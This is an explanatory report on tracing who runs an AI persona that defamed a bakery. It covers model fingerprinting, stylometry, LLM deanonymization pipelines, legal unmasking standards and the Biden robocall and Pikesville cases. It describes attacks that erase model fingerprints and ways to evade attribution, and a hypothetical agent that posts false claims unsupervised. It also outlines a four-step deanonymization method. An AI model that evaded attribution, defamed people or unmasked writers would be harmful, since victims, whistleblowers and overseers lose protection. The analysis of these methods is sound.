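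Inserted fingerprints have mostly failed against people who want to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes that identify a model by its answers to questions, most of them using inserted fingerprints, against a dishonest host who has the weights and wants to hide where they came from. Every fingerprint check failed for eight of the schemes, and 94 and 65 per cent of checks failed for the other two. The attacks left the models about as useful as before.

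Ordinary changes to a model can also erase its fingerprint. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that detection under two older schemes often dropped to zero after routine further training, while its own scheme passed every test in the paper. A missing fingerprint therefore doesn't rule out a match, but the right reply to a secret prompt is still strong evidence of one.

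A dishonest host can interfere with intrinsic tests that look inside the model unless the host has to hand the model over. If Finch runs on a home computer, an investigator would need that computer to run the tests, and once they had it, they would presumably know whose home it came from. So these tests are more useful to a developer in dispute with a known company than to a baker trying to identify an unknown person.

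### Does a persona hide the model?

A system prompt that sets a character does little to disguise which model wrote an ordinary post. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) had five open-weight models play 43 personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in a simulated network. They rotated the assignments so that the same persona ran on different models.

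A simple classifier that used only words and short sequences of letters identified the model behind a single post or comment 92 per cent of the time. For personas not in its training data, it was still right about the model 90 per cent of the time. It identified the persona 33 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing, so the models varied their writing by persona. But each model also repeated certain phrases across its personas. GLM-4's personas often said that something "resonates deeply", while those of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, often mentioned audit trails.

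*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a related effect inside the models. The researchers told several models to speak as the same pirate or the same scientist, then gave each model text written by itself and by the others. A model's predictions were more certain after its own text, whichever character they shared.

The model also affects what a persona does. *ANIMASK* (2026) replays fixed stories with different models in the roles and finds that the persona determines who a character is, while the model determines how far the character will go. If two reviewer personas with the same instructions but different models differ in how readily they accuse restaurants of poisoning people, part of the difference may come from the developer's training. That doesn't excuse an operator who chose the model and left it unsupervised.

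A persona reduces the accuracy of questioning a model more than that of reading its output. With two answers to each of 31 questions, Parikh identified 98 per cent of models that had no system prompt, but 86 per cent of those told "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." With four answers to each question, the second figure rose to 91 per cent. Equality tests do worse because they react to any change in a model's answers, including those caused by a persona. Parikh cites a study, AgentProv, in which an added prompt made one such test wrongly reject genuine models 67 per cent of the time.

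None of these personas was written to avoid detection. An operator who wanted to avoid it could tell the model not to use its characteristic phrases, or have a second model rewrite every post.

### Further training, distillation and mixtures

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, makes it harder to trace a model to its original. Modarres and colleagues adapted two open models to mathematics with add-ons of increasing strength, and the stronger the add-on, the easier it was to tell the adapted model from its original. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could identify which known model each of 22 suspect models came from. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 cases, and among the top three in 11. Its accuracy of 95 per cent applies to models as their developers released them.

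Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can transfer the teacher's habits. After Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent. Ko and colleagues used these inherited habits to trace distilled models to their teachers. They tested ATLAS on six models whose teachers were publicly known, and it identified the right teacher family every time, attributing between 63 and 94 per cent of each model's texts to that family.

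Distillation is mostly a hazard for the baker. Desai and colleagues found that their three best detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese labs Moonshot and Zhipu, to Claude. This is consistent with Anthropic's reports that both labs had distilled its models. An expert could therefore wrongly attribute the post about the bakery to Claude and send the baker to Anthropic, which would have no record of the call.

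Resemblance alone doesn't prove distillation either. ATLAS attributed 85 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.6 to Claude, but in that experiment it could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini. Fable 5.2, which could name any lab, correctly named Moonshot for 77 per cent of the Kimi K2.6 texts it was given. Parikh found that Writer's Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's nearest neighbours among 94 models, but warns that this shows only that they answer alike.

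Many agents use several models at once. Pasquini and colleagues had an application pass suspicious questions to another model chosen at random, which cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. They recovered most of it by switching to questions the application didn't recognise as suspicious. The nearest measurement for finished text is from Modarres and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 81 to 72 per cent when a second model paraphrased everything the first had written. If Finch's agent used one model in spring and another in summer, an expert who pooled all the reviews might name a model that had never written about Holm Street Bakery.

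### A model is not an account

Even a perfect identification of the model that wrote the post doesn't show who used it. Millions of accounts may share the same weights, so the fingerprint can't distinguish Finch's operator from a student asking for help with an essay. If only one company hosts the model, the baker at least knows which vendor to approach. If the model is open-weight, the baker may not know even that. Parikh found 15 services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash through a single marketplace.

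A method called FLIPS comes a little closer to identifying the operator. According to Parikh, it treats the same model under two different system prompts as two separate instances, and it told 237 such instances apart with 96 per cent accuracy. An investigator might use something similar to show that Dora Finch and another suspicious reviewer run on the same setup, but that still wouldn't reveal who operates them.

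Identifying the model matters most when the complaint is about the model itself. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V released it without crediting the model they had built it from. As Nasery and colleagues recount, members of the public exposed the connection by comparing the two models' behaviour, and the makers withdrew Llama3-V. A developer who wants to enforce a licence needs to show whose model is running and who is offering it, and the product's website often names the provider.

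A claimant in a product liability case also has to identify the right model, because they have to sue the producer of the defective product. The version can be decisive if the developer fixed the defect in a later release. Text alone is weak evidence of the version, as Fable 5.2's one success in 1,792 shows. A claimant who has already identified the operator would do better to ask for the operator's contracts and invoices.

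Finally, even a tentative identification of the model helps in deciding which company to serve first with a request for records. Vendors delete logs after a while, so starting with the most likely company saves time that the baker may not have. If the post reads like Claude, the baker's lawyer could write to Anthropic, and then to the companies that host Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If none of them finds a matching call, the baker has to rely on the social network's sign-up records again.

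## Can writing style reveal who is behind a persona?

If Dora Finch's operator typed the post about Holm Street Bakery, or drafted it for a model to polish, the post may contain some of the operator's writing habits. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, has a long record of identifying authors from such habits. But it depends on the author choosing the words, and Finch's operator may have left that to an agent.

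### Counting small words

Stylometrists mostly count function words such as "the", "of" and "but". Writers need these words whatever the subject, and the tutorial *Z-Scores for Stylometry* explains that people use them unconsciously and find them hard to control. Researchers also count short sequences of characters, which reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation.

The classic case is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays published in 1787 and 1788 in support of the U.S. Constitution and signed "Publius". Alexander Hamilton and James Madison were each said to have written the same twelve essays. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared those twelve with essays whose authors were known. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison hardly used it. The word was also rare in the disputed essays, and this evidence, combined with the rates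 of other small words, strongly favoured Madison as the author of all twelve.

The literary scholar John Burrows published a simpler method, Delta, in 2002. It first converts each word's rate into a z-score, which measures how far a text lies from the average of a reference collection, in standard deviations:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the disputed text's z-scores and a candidate's. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match.

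Suppose the baker suspects either a copywriter at the marketing agency or the owner of the rival bakery. An expert pools Finch's reviews, collects writing by both suspects and uses a large set of other restaurant reviews as the reference. The rates below are per thousand words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Finch | Copywriter | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
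| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (+1.0) | 64 (+0.5) | 52 (−1.0) |
| but | 6 | 2 | 3 (−1.5) | 4 (−1.0) | 8 (+1.0) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 30 (0.0) | 25 (−1.0) |

For the copywriter, Delta is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.67. For the rival, it is (2.0 + 2.5 + 0) / 3, or 1.5. The copywriter is the better match, even though the rival uses "of" exactly as often as Finch. Using z-scores also stops common words from dominating. Finch and the rival differ by 16 uses of "the" and only 5 of "but", yet the difference in "but" counts for more because most reviewers use that word at similar rates.

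A real analysis would measure the rates of a hundred or more different words, in much more text than one post. If a 60-word review contains a single "but", its rate is nearly 17 per thousand words. That is more than five standard deviations above the average, but we can't infer anything about the writer from that.

### A list, a pair or the whole world

In 2013 the *Sunday Times* received an anonymous tip that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith. The computer scientist Patrick Juola compared the book with a novel by Rowling and with books by three other British authors. He used four measures, including common words and four-character sequences. Rowling was the closest or second-closest match on every measure, and she soon admitted that she was Galbraith.

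Juola was choosing the book's author from a closed list. Delta also does this, and it always returns a name, like the classifiers that choose from a fixed list of models. Without the tip, Rowling might not have been on the list.

Verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts, so the answer can be no. It would suit the baker if the copywriter were the only suspect. With no suspects, the baker would need an open search, in which the author could be anyone.

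Verification now often relies on author embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers and is trained to place texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart. One widely used network, LUAR, was trained on Reddit posts. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested it on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. A cut-off of 0.265 separated the two groups best, though it misclassified some pairs.

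Embeddings also need enough text. In *PersonalBench* (2026), Sawant gave LUAR pairs of blog posts, some by one author and some by two. LUAR scored a same-author pair as more alike than a different-author pair 76 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 96 per cent when Sawant compared five posts at a time.

### Language models search for facts as well as style

Language models have made open search practical, mainly because they can read thousands of posts for clues about the writer's life. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. It therefore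 identified 67 per cent of the users (its recall), and 90 per cent of its answers were right (its precision). Each search cost between one and four dollars.

For larger searches, they built a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and finds the closest candidates.
3. A stronger model picks the best match from that shortlist, or none.
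4. A confidence score determines whether the system gives an answer.

The researchers used the pipeline to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99 per cent precision, it found 45 per cent of the right accounts, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method based on an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. In another test, they split Reddit users' histories into two periods a year apart and searched for each user's later period among 10,000 candidates. The pipeline found about a third of the matches at the same precision.

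These people may have been unusually easy to find. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide, and two halves of one account are more alike than a person's public and secret accounts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that their precision should carry over to real cases better than their recall.

Most of the evidence came from what people said about themselves, such as their jobs, home towns and interests. Because the pipeline searched summaries, little of the writers' own phrasing was left at that stage. A test on film forums measured how well tastes alone could identify people. At 90 per cent precision, the pipeline found 3 per cent of users who had discussed only one film in both sets of posts, but 48 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more.

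Desai and colleagues also ran their test on human authors, again giving the models a single text and no outside help. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. That rate was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year and 2 per cent for those with no earlier activity there.

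It's hard to say how much of this was style. In a test on 34 new research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named an author for 12 per cent of the papers when given topic keywords, 53 per cent when given the title and abstract, and 76 per cent when given the full text. The full text contains more of the authors' prose, but also more of their arguments and references. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 80 per cent of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17 per cent of the rest.

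If Finch's operator is a well-known food blogger who types the posts, a leading model might name them. It would have little chance of identifying a hobbyist who has never published anything. Using personal details in the posts to search for the operator is also risky. If Finch mentions a childhood in Leeds and a nut allergy, the model generating the posts may have made up both, and the search could lead to an unconnected woman who matches both details.

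### What is left when a model writes?

The more an AI model rewrites a person's text, the less of their style remains. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained software to recognise people's original writing, then tested it on new blog posts and emails that an AI assistant had rewritten. Correcting only grammar and spelling had little effect on accuracy. But when the assistant rewrote the texts to sound clear and professional, the accuracy of LUAR, an authorship-recognition model, fell from 82 to 15 per cent among 50 bloggers and from 71 to 19 per cent among 20 email writers. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice didn't prevent most of the loss.

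News articles were an exception, with accuracy falling only from 71 to 70 per cent. Each journalist covered a particular subject, so LUAR could still match articles by subject after rewriting had removed the style. A restaurant critic's favourite complaints might also survive rewriting.

LUAR identified all 20 bloggers from eight original posts each, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at around 50 per cent as more were added. Malik and Awan conclude that collecting more messages doesn't recover the identity lost in rewriting. Still, random guessing would be right only 5 per cent of the time, so an investigator with 300 of Finch's reviews might get a useful lead.

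How well style identifies a writer also depends on which model rewrites the text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested whether AI rewrites of personal stories could be matched to the originals by style. The matching was correct for 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but only 1.7 per cent of Claude Sonnet's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Random guessing would be correct 0.3 per cent of the time.

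Some operators edit a model's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who did this moved the text towards their own style, but it remained closer to the model's writing than to theirs. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that text written by AI has a recognisable pattern, including unusually varied vocabulary. Text edited by AI lacks that pattern and is harder to tell from ordinary human writing, so an expert may struggle to tell which kind of text they have.

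If the operator only gives instructions, the text may contain almost no trace of their writing style. A detector labelled 770 of the public peer reviews that Desai and colleagues collected as AI-generated, and the models they tested identified the reviewer for only 1 to 4 per cent of these. The baker may have even less chance of identifying the hobbyist who set Finch going and stopped reading in the spring. Those reviewers may have supplied some opinions, but the hobbyist may have contributed nothing to the post except a request to review restaurants.

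### Do several personas have the same operator?

An investigator who can't name Finch's operator may still be able to show that the same person runs other accounts. Suppose another invented reviewer, Milo Crane, also attacks Holm Street Bakery. The two accounts might share instructions, subjects or timing.

A model's instructions detectably affect how it writes. Sawant had a model imitate 50 bloggers, mostly from samples or descriptions of their writing. Texts imitating the same blogger were more alike than texts imitating different ones, and LUAR could tell the two kinds of pair apart 92 per cent of the time. Like the FLIPS method, such a test might group Finch and Crane together, but it might also group the personas of two strangers who had copied the same "witty restaurant critic" prompt from a website.

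The rarer a shared subject is, the more it suggests a common operator. Hundreds of reviewers might mention the most popular restaurant in town, but few would praise the rival bakery's rye bread in the same week that they accused Holm Street of poisoning people. The Netflix method gave less weight to films that many people had rated for the same reason.

Timing can mislead in a similar way. Two agents that post at seven minutes past every hour may use the same scheduling service, and a vendor's outage will silence thousands of unrelated accounts at once. It would be stronger evidence of a shared operator if Finch and Crane both switched from posting about cakes to posting about poisoning within ten minutes, then both stopped posting when the baker wrote to only one of them. The social network could check its records for this.

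The link could also help identify the operator. Someone who used false details for Finch may have carelessly used a real phone number for Crane, and that number could identify the person behind both.

### Can someone frame an innocent writer?

Style evidence can point to the wrong person if someone forges it, and people did this long before language models. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes how Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife and wrote to her family as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she liked semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because he put semicolons in different grammatical positions than she did.

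A model can copy many more habits than that. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five writing samples from each of 400 ordinary people, along with a summary of another text by the same person. Each model wrote a new version of that text from the summary, and verification software judged whether the person had written it. Four of the models also did this without samples.

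| Kind of writing | Accepted as the person's, with five samples (%) | Accepted with no samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97 | 93–94 |
| Emails | 96–97 | 85–86 |
| Forum posts | 50–66 | 49–57 |
| Blog posts | 17–21 | 8–10 |

Most of the news and email imitations passed even when the model had never seen the person's writing, so the figures for them are less alarming than they look. The software was probably responding largely to content, because it compared each imitation with a real text on the same subject. Giving the model samples of the person's writing made a clearer difference on blogs, where most imitations still failed.

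Zeng and Nini used GPT-4o to imitate people's emails, text messages and tweets, and tested the results with six verification methods. Most of the imitations failed, even with elaborate prompts. LUAR and a similar network, STAR, rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by other people. One likely reason is that GPT-4o varied its vocabulary more than people do, since people tend to repeat themselves.

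Newer models didn't do much better in Gupta and Ishihara's test on 100 Amazon reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro passed verification 32.5 per cent of the time, but the other five passed between 0 and 2.5 per cent. Gemini also copied about 700 sentences word for word under each of two prompts, while the reviewers themselves repeated 58 across their own reviews. An expert could catch this kind of forgery by searching the victim's published work for the same sentences.

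Attacks designed to fool verification software can be more effective. Alperin and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Ishihara, found that such attacks succeeded up to 78 per cent of the time.

An imitation is more likely to mislead an expert who works from a closed list of candidates, because even a poor imitation can be the best match. Sawant's imitations were further from their targets than two random bloggers were from each other, so a verifier should have rejected them, but they were still slightly closer to the intended target than to other people. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attribution software ranked the imitated blogger among its top five out of 100 candidates about 40 per cent of the time.

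If Finch's operator had told the model to write like a well-known newspaper critic, Delta might rank the critic as a closer match than the copywriter or the rival. The expert should run a separate verification test on the closest match and check whether a model wrote the post, but neither check would show who gave the model its instructions.

These imitation tests prompted models rather than fine-tuning them on the victim's own writing. Fine-tuning takes more effort and more text, so it is less of a threat to someone who has written a handful of reviews than to a newspaper critic with twenty years of published columns. The low success rates on blogs and product reviews are therefore weak evidence that a forger willing to train a model would fail.

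A model may be able to imitate a person's writing style without being given samples of it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, asked it to write two comments in that person's style, and then asked the same model who had written them. For 166 accounts that the model knew well and could already identify from real comments, it named the imitated person from at least one of the two fakes 45 per cent of the time. The same model wrote and judged the fakes, so a human reader might not have been fooled. But an investigator who asks a leading model who wrote a forged text may get the name of the person being imitated.

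### Whistleblowers and victims

These methods work best on people who write their own posts and have published a lot under their own names, such as an engineer who has blogged for ten years and now reports a safety problem anonymously. They would work much less well on Finch's operator, because an agent may have written everything the account posted. Routinely unmasking accounts by style would therefore expose many whistleblowers, activists and abuse survivors while missing some of the people who do the most harm.

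The engineer can't do much about it. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Asking an AI to disguise the text helps somewhat. In tests by Desai and colleagues, this cut Opus 5.5's success at identifying the writer from 17 to 10 per cent on Reddit comments, and from about 41 to 15 per cent on a set of private peer reviews. But if only four people attended the meeting the engineer describes, a reader can narrow the search to those four, however well the AI disguises the prose.

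The baker has a competing interest, since a false accusation can ruin a business while its author stays hidden. But the baker can compare Finch's posts with those of two or three people whom other evidence already points to, which would intrude on far fewer people than searching everyone who has ever written online. A shorter list also makes the writer easier to identify. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a list of 3,672 possible conference reviewers, its accuracy rose from 55 to 76 per cent. How strong a match should be before anyone names the copywriter depends partly on how the baker chose the suspects.

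AI developers could make open searches harder by having their models refuse them, but at present models rarely do. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when researchers used it through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop a careful attacker, because each step of their pipeline looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. Refusals would still help against less careful people, such as a manager who pastes an anonymous complaint into a chatbot and asks which employee wrote it. They wouldn't stop the baker's expert from comparing three suspects with Delta, which needs only word counts.

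## How sure must a court or platform be before it names someone?

A style test on Dora Finch's posts is much more trustworthy when there are three suspects than when every amateur restaurant reviewer in the country is a suspect, because a longer list contains more innocent people the test might flag.

### Why a good test can name the wrong person

Suppose 10,000 people could have written the post and exactly one of them did. A style test finds the true author 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That sounds excellent, but 0.1 per cent of 9,999 innocent people is about ten. The expected number of correct matches is 0.9, so the chance that any one match is right is:

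0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent

In this example, a flagged person has a 92 per cent chance of being innocent, even though the test wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. It is easy to confuse that error rate with the chance that a flagged person is innocent, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

Suppose the social network's records show that someone logged in to Finch's account from a particular office building. The true author would fit that record 90 per cent of the time, and 0.5 per cent of the other candidates use the building's network. Of the ten innocent people whom the style test flagged, we should expect 0.05 to fit the login record too. The expected number of correct matches falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Someone who matches both the style test and the login record therefore has a 0.81 / 0.86, or about 94 per cent, chance of being the author.

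A second style test wouldn't help nearly as much. The first test flagged those ten people because they write like Finch, and a second test of the same post will tend to flag them for the same reason. If it flags half of them again, and flags the true author 95 per cent of the time, the probability that someone flagged by both tests is the author rises only from 8 to 15 per cent. If the second test had the same error rates as the first but its errors were independent, that probability would be about 99 per cent.

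| Evidence | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|
| One style test, 10,000 candidates | 8% |
| The same, with only an even chance that the author is on the list | 4% |
| Two style tests on the same post | 15% |
| One style test and the login record | 94% |
| One style test, three suspects, one of whom is certainly the author | 99.8% |

Even the login record can fail to narrow the list. If the ten innocent matches all work at the marketing agency, where everyone has picked up the same house style, a login from the building's network fits all of them. And if an agent wrote the post by itself, every match on the list is false.

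### What each decision requires

How much certainty is enough depends on what happens to the person next.

| Decision | Who makes it | Proof normally needed | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or remove an account | Platform | Whatever the platform's rules require | An account or audience, which an appeal may restore |
| Unmask an anonymous user | Usually a judge | Evidence that the user committed a legal wrong | Anonymity, which nobody can restore |
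| Civil judgment | Judge or jury | More likely than not | Money, or an order to stop |
| Criminal conviction | Judge or jury | Beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty and a criminal record |

Platforms can act on weaker evidence than courts because they can reverse most of their decisions, but they also make far more decisions. If a platform ran a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent on 100 million human accounts, it would wrongly label 100,000 of them as machines. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for removals, and requires all but small platforms to handle complaints free of charge. A platform can also take down Finch's post without knowing who runs the account, and that removal might be most of what the baker needs.

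In a civil trial, a 94 per cent probability would normally be enough to establish who wrote the post. But about one in seventeen such defendants would be the wrong person, which is a good reason for a court to want evidence about the particular defendant as well. American public figures must prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones.

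### Unmasking an anonymous user

In the United States, the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so a claimant can't normally get a critic's name just by filing a lawsuit. Most state courts follow one of two decisions or apply a similar standard.

*Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) arose in New Jersey when a software company, Dendrite International, wanted Yahoo to identify people who had criticised it on a message board. The appeal court said that a claimant must:

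1. try to notify the anonymous poster, for example on the same message board, and allow time for a reply;
2. identify the exact statements at issue;
3. produce enough evidence on each element of the claim to support it if nobody contradicted it.

The judge then weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the plaintiff's case and the plaintiff's need for the name. Dendrite lost because it hadn't shown that the posts harmed it.

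In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councillor, Patrick Cahill, sought the name of an anonymous blogger who had accused him of "mental deterioration". The trial judge had required only that he bring the claim in good faith. Delaware's Supreme Court thought this standard much too low, since people could sue a critic merely to learn the name and then drop the case. It kept the duty to notify the poster, left out *Dendrite*'s separate weighing of interests, and required enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which ends a case that no reasonable jury could decide for the claimant. It also excused public figures from proving actual malice at this stage, because they can hardly prove what the writer knew before learning who the writer is. Cahill still lost, because the court thought reasonable readers would take the posts as opinion.

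The baker would have a stronger case than either of them because the post makes a factual claim. A clean inspection report and a few weeks of poor takings would support the baker's case. But the baker's notice might not reach the operator. If the baker posts it under Finch's review, the agent might treat it as feedback and never pass it on.

Both standards test whether the post was unlawful and don't require evidence of who wrote it. The name the network provides may be only a starting point, because the broadband bill can be in the name of the writer's landlord. In England the baker could ask for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which makes someone involved in another person's wrongdoing disclose who did it. The court requires an arguable case and a real need for the information, and considers whether disclosure would be proportionate.

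### A court clerk instead of a judge

The NO FAKES bill would create a faster procedure for people whose voice or face someone has copied. Under the U.S. Senate committee's text, the claimant gives the clerk of any federal district court a copy of the takedown notice, a draft subpoena, and a sworn declaration that the subpoena is meant to identify the alleged violator and protect rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk "shall expeditiously issue" the subpoena, and the platform must disclose any identifying information it has. No judge reviews the evidence, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the user about the subpoena.

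The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in Deeplinks' *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed* (2025) that the subpoena in the 2025 version of the bill would unmask people "without any form of proof", and that targets of criticism already abuse a similar subpoena in copyright law. For example, a company that owned the copyright in some photographs used one to seek the name of a Twitter user who had posted them while mocking a billionaire. A federal judge in California quashed that subpoena in 2022, but only because Twitter had chosen to fight it. A smaller service might have handed over the name.

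The bill's penalty for careless takedown notices would come too late for a whistleblower whose employer already has the name.

The case for speed is also strong. A scammer with a cloned voice can empty a pensioner's bank account in an afternoon, platforms delete login records, and a lawsuit against an unknown defendant can take months and cost more than the victim has lost. But most of the urgency is in stopping the replica and saving the records. The bill's takedown procedure already stops the replica. A clerk could issue a same-day order for the platform to preserve its records, and a judge could decide on disclosure after the user had a chance to respond. The victim would wait some weeks longer in most cases, but the user would keep the protection that *Dendrite* and *Cahill* give.

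### Getting a technical test into court

A federal judge has to decide whether a jury may hear the baker's expert at all. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug, the Supreme Court told judges to check the reliability of scientific testimony before admitting it. They can consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method, and whether it can be tested;
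- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how experts use it;
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the core of this test. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. (Some states still use an older test that looks mainly at general acceptance.)

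A court can't learn much from an error rate measured on the wrong kind of text. For example, a jury that hears how accurate a classifier was on text from last year's models could misjudge how well it works on text from a newer one. An expert who used Burrows's Delta could at least show the court which words she had counted and let the other side count them again.

It's less clear what happens when no expert testifies. Suppose the baker's nephew pastes the post into a chatbot, asks who wrote it, and offers the printout as evidence. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, and the nephew isn't an expert. A committee of the federal judiciary drafted Rule 707 to hold such output to the same reliability requirements.

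*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how the draft changed after many public commenters thought its coverage of all "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. The revised version covers artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional cases, other proof such as convincing validation tests could be enough. Under the draft's notes, judges should consider whether anyone can reproduce the output and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. The nephew's printout would probably fail. A vendor's private watermark detector could also fail if the vendor refused to let the other side's expert test it.

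Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* collects the objections to the rule. A lawyers' association feared that it would catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried about the cost of experts for poorer litigants, and the Justice Department thought Rule 702 was already sufficient. The last objection is hard to reconcile with the nephew's case. The one about cost is serious, though, because the baker may be able to afford a chatbot but not a computational linguist.

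The rule is not in force. In June 2026 the judiciary's senior rules committee sent it back for further study, and the drafting committee scheduled a symposium for October. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### The fake Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was not involved.

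Pindrop, a voice-security company, compared the audio with the output of more than a hundred speech generators and concluded that it very likely came from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. ElevenLabs then suspended the account responsible. The model fingerprint had worked, but the public still did not know whose account it was.

Tracing the calls revealed more. American phone companies trace illegal calls by having each company report which company passed the call to it. Within about two weeks, New Hampshire's attorney general had named Life Corporation, a Texas firm, as the source of the calls and Lingo Telecom as the company that put them on the network. The public still did not know which client had ordered them.

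Then Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording in under twenty minutes. He said Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him $150, and he had text messages and payment records to support his account. Carpenter said he hadn't known how Kramer would use the audio. Kramer soon admitted he was behind the calls.

Nobody after that disputed who had done it, yet the legal results varied widely.

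| Proceeding | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission against Lingo | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| Federal Communications Commission against Kramer | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| New Hampshire's criminal case against Kramer | Acquittal on all 22 counts, June 2025 |
| Voters' civil suit against three companies | Settlements, 2025 |
| Voters' civil suit against Kramer | Default judgment, November 2025: $22,500 and an injunction |

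The commission fined Kramer for the false caller ID, so it did not need to prove anything about the voice. Phone companies sign calls digitally to vouch for the number they display, and Lingo gave these calls the highest grade without properly checking that the caller had a right to Sullivan's number. This mistake is also relevant to provenance records, because it put a valid signature on false information.

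Kramer faced criminal charges of voter suppression, which carries up to seven years in prison, and impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer admitted orchestrating the message but the jury acquitted him. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party hadn't sanctioned it, and that Biden wasn't a candidate in it. Jurors don't give reasons, but better voice forensics could not have helped the prosecution, because Kramer had already conceded everything forensics could show.

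The League of Women Voters and three individual voters sued Kramer under the federal Voting Rights Act, telephone law and state election law. He never responded, so the court entered a default judgment without testing the evidence at trial. The Center Square reports that each of the three voters won $7,500. Kramer told reporters he wouldn't pay. He has also refused to pay the $6 million fine, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

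### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024, a recording spread through Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, in which a voice like that of the principal, Eric Eiswert, made racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert said it wasn't him, but many people didn't believe him. The school district put him on leave, he received threats, and police guarded his home.

Forensic analysis of the recording helped to clear him. An analyst at the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content and background noise added afterwards. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. Neither analysis identified who made it, because thousands of people had access to voice-cloning tools.

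Police got the name from ordinary account records. Someone had first emailed the recording to three staff members from an anonymous Gmail account. Google's records showed that the account's recovery phone number belonged to one of the three, the athletic director Dazhon Darien. Police also traced an IP address connected with the account to his grandmother. Darien had a motive, because Eiswert had been looking into a suspicious payment that Darien had authorised, and the school's network records showed that Darien had searched for AI tools.

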